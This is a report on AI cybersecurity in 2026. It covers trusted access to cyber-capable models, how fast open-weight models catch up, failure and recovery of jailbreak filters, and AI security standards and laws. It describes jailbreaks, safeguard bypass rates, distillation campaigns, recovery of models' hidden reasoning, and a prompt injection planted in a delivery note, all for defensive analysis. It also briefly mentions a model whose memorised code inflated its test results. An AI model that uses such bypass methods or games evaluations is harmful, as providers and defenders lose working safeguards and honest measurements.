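Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with a much smaller group of about 50 organisations, made up of the launch partners and more than 40 others. It did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and said in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined, according to Techzine, which cites the Financial Times.

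OpenAI's programme reaches many more people than Anthropic's. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### What the partners found and fixed

After one month, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found using Claude Opus 4.6 on an earlier version. Outsiders can't check the total, because Anthropic and its partners keep most of the details secret until users have installed the fixes.

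Anthropic reports that, in its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as claimed. The model therefore overstated a flaw's severity more often than it reported one that didn't exist.

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a June count of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixed, or 6%. The two counts probably cover different sets of flaws, so they don't show that patching slowed down. Many of the reports were only weeks old, but maintainers, who are often volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more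 slowly.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can overrule a provider's choice of users. On 9 June, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 for the public, with filters, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to apply it user by user. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

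Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's limits on cyber tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm describes the government's order as the first known American use of export controls for this purpose. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

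On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered "deemed" exports, where someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

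Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 in the suspension along with everyone else. With better identity records, Anthropic could have maintained access for American users, but those records would also make it easier to exclude foreign defenders in future.

### Who gets left out

Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as cybersecurity's "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets access may find flaws that its competitors can't. The AI companies benefit too, since selective access lets them sell a powerful model without offering it to everyone. These interests are a reason to publish the selection criteria and allow appeals, though they don't make the companies' choices wrong.

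Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Its roughly 200 partners are at most one in a thousand of these. But the number of partners understates how many people benefit, because one repair can protect everyone who uses the software. For instance, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw, which the maintainers have since fixed, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. A hospital with its own unusual software, however, benefits little from repairs to software that other people use.

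Independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them, and a provider may find it harder to verify someone abroad. OpenAI's route for individuals helps, as long as the applicant can produce the required documents.

Admitting more people also creates more accounts to steal. If each organisation had a hypothetical 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss in a given year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. At least one criminal has already tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a requirement for phishing-resistant logins from 1 June. A physical security key, for example, won't work on a fake login page, but it doesn't stop a thief who copies an API key from a company's server or an employee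 who misuses their own account.

### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

The main objection to trusted access is that attackers can wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities and no enforceable filters. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long they would have to wait by matching open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well and comparing their release dates.

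Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that these figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

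At first, that jump looked hard to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The model did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder.

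GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model for Z.AI during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights came out in late August, nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The newspaper adds that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems.

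Anthropic has an interest in portraying an unrestricted competitor as dangerous, and it has accused Z.AI of copying American models' cyber skills. But an outside test by the security firm Irregular also found substantial ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a different assessment, so GLM-5.3 may be nearly level with Mythos at writing exploits but well behind the newest closed models at carrying out whole attacks.

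GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws is also hard to judge because the model has memorised some open-source code. When Irregular planted flaws in such code, the model's memory of the original contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean version to compare the code with. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation affects comparisons between GLM-5.3 and those models less than it affects the absolute scores.

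Refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in tests. Even if the safeguards had done well, that would have meant little, since CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. No one can recall the copies, either. The US government took Fable 5 offline over a reported jailbreak, and about two months after it came back, anyone could download a model with strong exploit skills and hardly any safeguards.

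### What a head start is worth

A defender benefits from the delay only if users install the repair before attackers get a comparable model. The time left over is

margin = L − (A + F + P + D)

where L is the open-weight lag, A is the wait for access, F is the time to find the flaw, P is the time to write a patch and D is the time users take to install it.

The examples below use a lag of 120 or 210 days. They assume that finding a flaw takes 30 days. A quick patch takes 14 days, the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software, and a slow one takes 90, the usual limit before a finder publishes a flaw. Users then have 45 days to install the patch, about the usual interval between a patch's release and the flaw's publication. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June had waited about 56 days for access.

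| Defender | Days needed | Margin with a 4-month lag | Margin with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partners, quick patch | 89 | 31 days | 121 days |
| First partners, slow patch | 165 | −45 days | 45 days |
| June partners, quick patch | 145 | −25 days | 65 days |
| June partners, slow patch | 221 | −101 days | −11 days |

A negative margin means that attackers could have the model while some users are still exposed. With a four-month lag, only the first row is positive, and an eight-week wait for access is longer than even a quick defender's margin. Z.AI's two-week delay is about long enough to write one average patch, but leaves no time to install it.

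The table covers one flaw at a time, and a backlog makes the result worse. If a project has 60 serious flaws and can repair five a week, repairing them all takes 12 weeks. With time set aside for searching and installing, a four-month lag leaves 45 days for repairs, enough to fix about 32 flaws. A seven-month lag leaves enough time to fix all 60. For a project like this, money for maintainers could protect more users than earlier access to a better model.

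These margins apply only to attackers who need an open-weight model. A skilled state group may find the flaw on its own, and a criminal may steal access to a closed model. Excluded defenders don't have to wait either, because publicly available models already find many flaws. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source projects, partly because they were repairing their own code.

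Trusted access therefore can't keep these abilities from attackers for long, but it can give defenders a new head start with each stronger closed model. Defenders have to search again each time, since a stronger model may find flaws the last one missed, as Mozilla's results suggest. If a better model arrives every four months, a project that needs 165 days to find flaws, patch them and distribute the fixes will have to start the next round before it has finished the last.

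## What happens when a defence fails?

When a defence fails, the damage depends largely on how long the provider takes to notice the attack, stop it and repair the weakness. AI companies have published few of these times. The shortest published times are for banning accounts, which is quicker than fixing the flaw that the accounts exploited. Providers also have to decide in advance whether the system should allow or refuse requests when a filter stops working, because either can do harm.

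### How long recovery takes

The table divides a recovery into four intervals and applies them to the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026.

| Interval | From | Until | OpenAI's July campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | the first hostile activity | staff or software recognise it | between 0 and 27 days |
| Time to contain | recognition | the attack stops | whatever remains of the 27 days |
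| Time to repair | recognition | the provider has closed the weakness and checked the fix | no date given, but some fixes in place by 30 September |
| Time to prevent recurrence | recognition | the provider has closed related routes and added tests for them | unfinished on 30 September |

The first two intervals lasted 27 days in total, from the first activity on 1 July to full disruption by 28 July, but the length of each is uncertain. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July. If so, it noticed at once but took almost four weeks to stop the campaign, and would need to respond faster. But OpenAI refers only to the "earliest observed activity", which investigators could have found in the logs later. If OpenAI noticed only when traffic surged on 24 July, it took 23 days to notice and four to contain the campaign, and would need better detection.

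The Tribune reports that the repairs included blocking the replay of another user's encrypted reasoning. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI still needed more checks against attacks that work through tool output.

Anthropic reported in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic. That time covers both detection and containment, but only in the fastest cases, and a typical time would be more informative. In the espionage case of 2025, Anthropic spent ten days after detection mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). That investigation involved more work because Anthropic also had to establish whose networks the attackers had targeted.

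Fast bans help less if the attacker can quickly open new accounts, which in Anthropic's case took only hours, according to Just Security. If an account survives for B hours and a replacement takes R hours, the attacker has a working account for

B / (B + R)

of the time. With a replacement time of four hours, bans after two days leave the attacker active 92% of the time, and bans after two hours leave them active 33% of the time. An attacker who keeps spare accounts ready reduces R to almost nothing and is active nearly all the time, so fast bans work best when accounts are also hard to open. Bans cost the provider money too. Anthropic says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight these campaigns.

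### When the filter stops working

A filter can crash, lose its connection or take too long to return a score. When this happens, a system that fails open sends the request to the model unchecked, while a system that fails closed refuses it. If the filter times out on 0.1% of 10 million daily requests, the system either lets through or refuses 10,000 unchecked requests a day.

Suppose 100 of the 10 million requests are forbidden. If timeouts occur at random, failing open lets through one unchecked forbidden request about every ten days. Failing closed turns away almost 10,000 legitimate requests every day, twice as many as a filter with a 0.05% false positive rate blocks by mistake. Failing open looks better on these numbers, but timeouts may not be random. An attacker who discovers that very long inputs make the filter time out can send every forbidden request that way.

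Retrying the filter once helps if timeouts are independent, because only about 10 of the 10,000 would time out twice. But if the filter is timing out because it is overloaded, retries add to the load and prolong the problem.

A fallback is a simpler replacement that takes over from the failed part. In a cascade, the first filter, which uses less compute, may still work when the second is down. The first stage of Anthropic's most efficient cascade flagged about 5.5% of traffic for the second stage. If the system refused everything the first stage flagged, it would refuse about 550,000 of 10 million requests a day, compared with about 5,000 when both stages work. It could instead send the flagged requests to a weaker model, or refuse only those about the most dangerous subjects.

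Software called a circuit breaker decides when to switch to the fallback. It counts recent failures and stops calling the filter when there are too many, for example when half of the last 100 calls have failed. After a pause, it sends the filter a few test requests and restores it if they succeed. Without a circuit breaker, every request during an outage waits for the full timeout. At 10 million requests a day, about 116 arrive each second, so a two-second timeout would keep about 230 requests waiting at any moment. Attackers may try to trip the breaker, which is harmless only if the fallback also stops them.

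Updates can also break a filter. A staged rollout limits the damage by first sending the new version only a small share of the traffic. Suppose a service receives about 10 million requests a day, and a faulty update blocks 0.5% of requests instead of the usual 0.05%. If the new version handles 1% of the traffic, staff would see about 500 blocks in a day instead of 50. They could then restore the old version after about 450 unnecessary refusals, whereas a full release would have caused about 45,000.

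Restoring an old version of a defence, known as rollback, may bring back a jailbreak that the update fixed. Staff can therefore roll back in stages. They return a small share of traffic to the old version, check that this version still works with the current model, and keep a narrow rule against the known jailbreak while they repair the update.

### Attacks on availability and cost

An attacker can cause an outage by making the model do too much work. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry by the open-source security community OWASP, defines the underlying weakness as letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (computations by the model). The entry also covers model extraction, because attackers who copy a model also exploit weak limits on use.

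Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth place in the list OWASP (2026) released in September. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, the entry now focuses on the drain on reasoning models and the difference between an attack's cost to the attacker and its cost to the victim. A short question can make a reasoning model generate thousands of tokens. An attacker may also get an agent to repeat a task without finishing it. The higher ranking doesn't show how often such attacks happen or how much damage they do.

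Ordinary traffic can overload an AI service. When DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1, the company had underestimated how much computing power the long reasoning would need, and heavy traffic used up what was available. An attacker can create the same conditions with far fewer requests. If 1% of requests take 20 times as much computation as usual, the total load rises by 19%. A service using 80% of its capacity would then use 95%, and one using 85% would have more work than it could handle, so everyone's requests would wait in a growing queue.

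A company that rents its model and pays by the token may first notice a failed defence on its bill. OWASP calls an attack on the victim's budget "denial of wallet". Suppose a tax chatbot answers 5,000 questions a day at one cent each, for a daily cost of $50. An attacker who sends one request a minute, each costing 30 cents, adds $432 a day. A rate limit that counts requests might not stop this, because one request a minute is normal for a busy customer. If the company caps each request at three cents of computation, the attack adds about $43 a day.

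OWASP recommends limits on input size, the number of requests per user, the time spent on each operation and the number of queued actions. Each limit also affects some honest customers. A cap on reasoning cuts off difficult questions as well as malicious ones, and a spending limit for the whole service lets an attacker use up the budget and shut everyone out. Separate limits for each user avoid the second problem unless the attacker has many accounts. OWASP also advises designing the system to keep part of the service running under heavy load. The tax chatbot might, for example, keep answering short questions and postpone long documents.

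The input filter needs the same protection. If it has to process an enormous document before the system checks the document's length, an attacker can overload the filter without reaching the model.

### Reports from outsiders

Providers often learn of a weakness from someone outside the company. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports it privately and gives the provider time to fix it before publishing. A bug bounty gives the finder a reason to report the weakness instead of selling it.

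The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from several companies' models followed this process. Their paper is dated 10 August, and Johnson says they reported the attacks to OpenAI that same month. If both dates are right, the attacks stopped working within about ten days of the report. OpenAI was already fighting the distillation campaign in July, so it may have closed some of the routes earlier.

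The disclosure came too late to prevent the July campaign, but it revealed related attacks that moved reasoning between models or exploited the shortening of long conversations. OpenAI said other companies' models had the same vulnerability. When several companies share a weakness, publishing it as soon as the first company has fixed it puts the others at risk.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) points out that looking for new jailbreaks works best if most of the people who find them are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. A bounty can encourage well-meaning people to search, but it can't guarantee that their methods will resemble those of attackers, because an attacker with an especially good method has good reason to keep it secret.

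### Retraining a filter on a few examples

Once a provider knows of a jailbreak, it has to stop rewordings as well as the original. Peng and colleagues tested whether a filter could learn to do this from a single example. For each of six known jailbreak strategies, they gave a language model one successful example, and the model wrote about 1,000 new attacks in the same style, aimed at different forbidden requests. They then fine-tuned an input filter, Llama Guard 2, on these attacks and on harmless questions.

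The researchers tested the filter in front of three language models. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies, such as one with a different cipher. With the generated attacks, the average success rate over both sets of test attacks was about 1.3%, compared with 12% when the researchers repeated the original examples instead.

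Peng and colleagues also had a language model write search patterns to block the attacks. The patterns worked well against the same strategies but much less well against altered ones. A provider could still use a pattern as a stopgap while retraining the filter.

Retraining the filter hardly increased refusals of harmless questions. Peng and colleagues think this was partly because the filter got used to the collection those questions came from. The same collection was used for both training and testing, and Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen it before. They also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they didn't test attackers who know how the retraining works. They warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do substantial damage.

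Later work has turned this into a repeated process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that continues to learn from unfamiliar jailbreaks after release. It reached its best protection against a new attack after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. Attacks in Zulu or Base64 needed more updates. Afterwards, its F1 score on familiar prompts was still 85 to 86%. (F1 combines the share of forbidden prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.) The number of updates doesn't show how long a repair takes, because staff must also notice the attack, check the new version and release it.

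*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small filter in commercial use through six rounds of retraining. A monitoring system scans live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and harmful content, and starts a round when it confirms one. Each new version is built from the current filter, which also helps select the training data. This makes updates easier to automate, but the filter could pass on its blind spots. Each new version therefore needs to be tested on attacks and harmless requests that the system didn't select.

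### Rehearsing a failure

Average recovery times from real incidents are usually too short, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. In a rehearsal, the organisers know when the failure began and can record whether the team missed it. The rehearsal should run on a separate copy of the system, or use harmless stand-ins for forbidden requests, and the staff on duty shouldn't know when it will start.

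| Rehearsal | What to record |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the filter for 15 minutes | time until the fallback takes over, forbidden requests let through, honest requests refused |
| Use a new jailbreak from an ordinary-looking account | time to notice, contain and repair, and successful attacks in the meantime |
| Send documents that cause very long computations | money spent before a limit stops them, and delay for other users |
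| Release a faulty filter update | time until staff restore the old version, and whether old jailbreaks work again |

Suppose the organisers of a week-long exercise stage ten attacks. The team notices seven, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 30 hours, and misses the other three. The median detection time for the seven is five hours. If the three misses count as longer than a week, the median for all ten is 14 hours, halfway between 8 and 20. The 14-hour median is fairer, and the team should report the three misses separately.

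The team should also set its time limits before the exercise, based on how quickly an attacker could do harm. A month was enough for the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example, but if an attacker needs only an hour to get a working exploit, the team has to contain the attack within that hour, even if the full repair takes longer. It could do so by temporarily blocking the whole subject. The exercise should then test whether anyone on the night shift has the knowledge and authority to impose the block.

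Someone who didn't write the fix should attack the system again before the team considers the weakness fixed. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests three tests: the original strategy with new requests, altered versions of the strategy, and harmless questions. The team should run these tests on the system customers use, because a fix that works in the laboratory can fail there if a setting is wrong.

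## What do standards and laws require, and what does an audit show?

Standards for AI security mostly require a company to have defences, test them and keep records, but few specify how well a defence must work. An accurate certificate can therefore reveal little about how often attacks succeed, and there seems to be no published evidence that certified systems suffer fewer incidents. Legal requirements are stricter for developers of the largest models than for companies that build products on them.

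### NIST's MEASURE 2.7

Item MEASURE 2.7 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems, but it sets no pass mark.

NIST's accompanying playbook suggests how to do this. Red teams can attack or overload the system and check whether it returns to normal. Useful metrics include downtime, the rate of unusual events, response times and the time an attacker needs to bypass a defence. The playbook also suggests limiting request rates, watermarking outputs to deter model extraction, auditing suppliers' security and sharing attack patterns with other organisations.

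A company that did all this would have most of the figures it needs to judge its defences. But the suggestions are optional, and a company that ran one weak test and recorded the result could also say it had evaluated and documented its security.

In separate draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, NIST notes that the risk depends on the model, attackers' motives and resources, how companies build the model into applications, and society's defences. A company that rents a model therefore can't rely on the developer alone to manage that risk.

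### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is much more specific. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is an American start-up that also deals in insurance for AI agents. Each requirement has core controls, which a company "should" have, and most also have supplementary ones, which it "may" have. The table summarises five requirements from the 15 July 2026 release, as reproduced in AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

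| Requirement | Core controls | Supplementary controls |
|---|---|---|
| B001, third-party testing of adversarial robustness | a list of attack types, tests at least every quarter, secure records, repairs based on the findings | coordination with other security tests |
| B002, detecting adversarial input | monitoring and alerts, incident logs and responses, quarterly reviews | detection before the model processes the input, links to other security tools |
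| B004, "Implement safeguards to prevent probing or scraping of external AI endpoints" | telling heavy legitimate use from hostile use, rate limits, simulated outside attacks, repairs | none |
| B005, "Implement real-time input filtering using automated moderation tools" | a moderation tool that filters inputs before they reach the model | explaining thresholds, telling users about blocks, logging flagged prompts, measuring errors and delay |
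| F001, "Implement or document guardrails to prevent AI-enabled misuse for cyber attacks and exploitation" | the model developer's test results on offensive cyber capabilities and mitigations | detecting and blocking malicious requests |

Of the three requirements, B004 (scraping) is the most demanding because its core controls include an attack test. B005 (input filtering) requires a filter as its core control, but measuring how often the filter makes mistakes is only supplementary. F001 (cyber misuse) requires the company to have the developer's test results, but the company doesn't have to block anything itself.

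AIUC's public registry records which requirements are mandatory, but its filing doesn't include this. An older third-party copy on myctrl.tools lists B004 (*Prevent AI endpoint scraping*) as mandatory and B005 (*Implement real-time input filtering*) as optional, both with a 12-month cycle. If B005 is still optional, a company can be certified without an input filter. Buyers should check each requirement's current status in the registry and ask which optional ones the certificate covers.

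The same copy lists typical evidence. For B004, this evidence includes screenshots of the anomaly detection and rate-limit settings, an outside penetration test, and records of each repair from discovery to release. For B005, the main evidence is a screenshot of the moderation tool's rules, thresholds and actions.

External auditors accredited for AIUC-1 assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman, one of these auditors, says it collects evidence, writes reports and gives guidance on certification. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process typically takes four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months.

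### A customer-service agent on a rented model

Suppose a parcel company has an agent that answers customers' questions, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds of up to $50. The agent runs on another firm's model and receives 3,000 messages a day.

For B004, the parcel company shows the auditor its limit of 40 messages per customer per day, its rules for spotting unusual use and its latest penetration test. It needs usage records and alerts for its API key from the model's developer, because all its customers' requests reach the developer through that key. It also needs a way to attach an identifier to each customer's requests.

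A screenshot can prove that the limit exists, but a technical test shows whether it stops a scraper with many accounts. Testers with 200 accounts could send 8,000 messages a day without exceeding the limit. If they opened all the accounts with one phone number and nobody noticed, the defence would have failed even though the screenshot was accurate. AIUC-1 mentions distributed attacks only as an example of what to test, so the company should make sure its testers include them.

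For B005, the company shows which tool screens messages, which thresholds apply to each category and what happens to flagged messages. The developer should explain which filters it runs and whether the company can see when they block something. Read literally, B005 requires a filter that acts before the input reaches the model. But myctrl.tools lists Claude's content filtering among its example tools, so an auditor might accept the developer's own filter.

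A test also measures the filter's error rates. If the filter stops 285 of 300 hostile messages and 12 of 600 honest ones, its detection rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 2%. At 3,000 messages a day, nearly all honest, it would wrongly stop about 60. Testers should also hide an instruction in a delivery note that the agent reads, because a filter that checks only customers' messages would miss it.

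For F001, the company shows the developer's safety report for the exact model version it uses. The report should cover how well the model can carry out cyberattacks and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can design such evaluations around the threats they have identified. Those threats are likely to include attacks on power grids, but not misuse of a parcel company's agent.

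In a technical test, testers would ask the agent itself for attack code, disguising the request in several ways, and record how often it complied. They should also check the access settings, in case someone has turned on the reduced refusals meant for vetted security staff.

In its filing to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argues that an assessment limited to the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. That is a good reason not to rely on the developer's report alone, yet the only core control in F001 is evidence about the underlying model. AIUC's own tests may partly fill this gap, but F001 doesn't require them to.

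AIUC also advises financial institutions to rely on records of what an agent did, such as its inputs, tool calls and approvals, rather than on its written reasoning. This advice makes sense for the parcel company too, especially since leading providers now hide the full reasoning. A log of 40 refunds to one address in an hour is better evidence of a problem than the agent's explanation of why each refund seemed justified.

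### The UK code and ETSI's standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems in general, not only agents. It is voluntary, and the government intended it as the basis for a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Sotiropoulos's government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* identifies the planned standard as TS 104 223, a technical specification that ETSI published in 2025 and later developed into a full European standard, EN 304 223.

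Both the code and the standard contain 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. They set separate duties for the model's developer and the organisation that operates the system, so they suit the parcel company's situation. A developer that offers an API must protect it against attacks, for instance with rate limits that make reverse engineering harder. Developers must test systems before release, and operators must test them before deployment with the developers' support. The documents recommend independent testers but don't require them.

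The UK code and ETSI's standard are voluntary, so words such as "must" apply only to organisations that choose to follow them or are required to by a customer contract. Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate. AIUC-1 goes further by requiring quarterly adversarial tests, while the other two cover how to develop and retire a system securely in more detail.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. These include many systems used in recruitment and credit scoring. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoned training data, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Providers can make them robust through backups or fail-safe plans.

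These duties are not yet in force. National Law Review reports that a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The parcel company's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it even then.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

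Developers can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks, including offensive cyber capability. The code lists input and output filters, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users as possible safeguards. A developer can choose among them but must justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

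Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give information about the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. The parcel company could use this information for F001, though it may not include detailed results of cyberattack tests.

### State laws and reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased model weights. Neither law requires developers to use a particular filter or to limit scraping.

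| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for Article 55 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | voluntary, though Article 55 itself requires reports without undue delay |

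The reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident or recognises it as one. A developer that takes 23 days to notice an attack can therefore report it 26 days after it began and still meet a 72-hour deadline. These rules encourage fast reporting more than good detection.

The definitions also leave out much of the abuse that providers have disclosed. California's main categories involve death, injury or catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). A campaign that copies a model's answers probably wouldn't count. The parcel company isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under either state law. But if its agent leaked European customers' addresses, the company would generally have 72 hours to tell the regulator under EU data protection law.

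### What a certificate shows

An AIUC-1 certificate shows that a company met specified criteria for a particular system. AIUC distinguishes this from assurance, which assesses whether the controls suit a particular use and work in practice. It adds that neither certification nor assurance guarantees safety or relieves the company of responsibility.

The certificate's value depends on the evidence behind it. A written policy shows what the company intends to do, and a screenshot shows how the company had configured a tool on one day. Logs can show whether the tool kept working over several months, but only a test against suitable attacks shows whether the tool stops them. An auditor may have all four kinds of evidence for one requirement and only a written policy for another.

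The evidence also goes out of date. AIUC recommends reassessing a system after material changes, such as a new model version, a different system prompt or an additional tool. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model at first resisted jailbreaks less well. If the parcel company changed models the day after a quarterly test, it could run an untested configuration for almost three months. Under AIUC-1, companies decide which changes need approval (a 10% change in evaluation results is given as an example), but approval isn't the same as a new security test.

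A customer who receives a certificate should therefore ask for the report behind it. The most useful details are the model version, the date and scope of the tests, the number of successful attacks and any unresolved problems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends AIUC-1 to companies whose customers press them to show how they govern AI. This pressure can lead a company to improve its defences, but it also gives the company a reason to do as little as possible to get the certificate.

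### Insurance and conflicts of interest

AIUC's founders argue that insurance can improve safety because an insurer that has to pay for an AI agent's mistakes has a reason to demand effective controls and charge careless companies more. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist presents insurance as a third option besides regulation, which he considers hard to get right, and AI companies' voluntary commitments, which he says the companies are already weakening. He compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security audit framework that start-ups use to reassure business customers.

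The argument is strongest if the organisation that certifies the agent also pays the claims. AIUC sells the insurance, but a seller doesn't always bear the losses. In an invented example, a customer pays a partner insurer a $100,000 premium and AIUC keeps 15% as commission. AIUC would earn $15,000 whether or not the agent failed, while the insurer would pay a $1 million claim. AIUC would still suffer if the insurer ended the partnership or customers lost confidence in the standard, but this loss would be smaller and come later.

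AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It could lose both a certification customer and an insurance sale if a test is strict. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor, so auditors compete for business and have a reason not to be known as difficult. One critic, Zack Korman, argues that combining these roles in one company creates a conflict of interest at each stage.

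Such conflicts of interest are common when companies pay for their own certification, and they aren't evidence that AIUC has passed an unsafe system. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says customers should be free to use equivalent methods. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". Because AIUC publishes the standard and its change history, outsiders can see if it loosens a requirement. The conflict would matter less if AIUC also published failure rates and let whoever pays the claims appoint the testers.

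### Do certified systems have fewer incidents?

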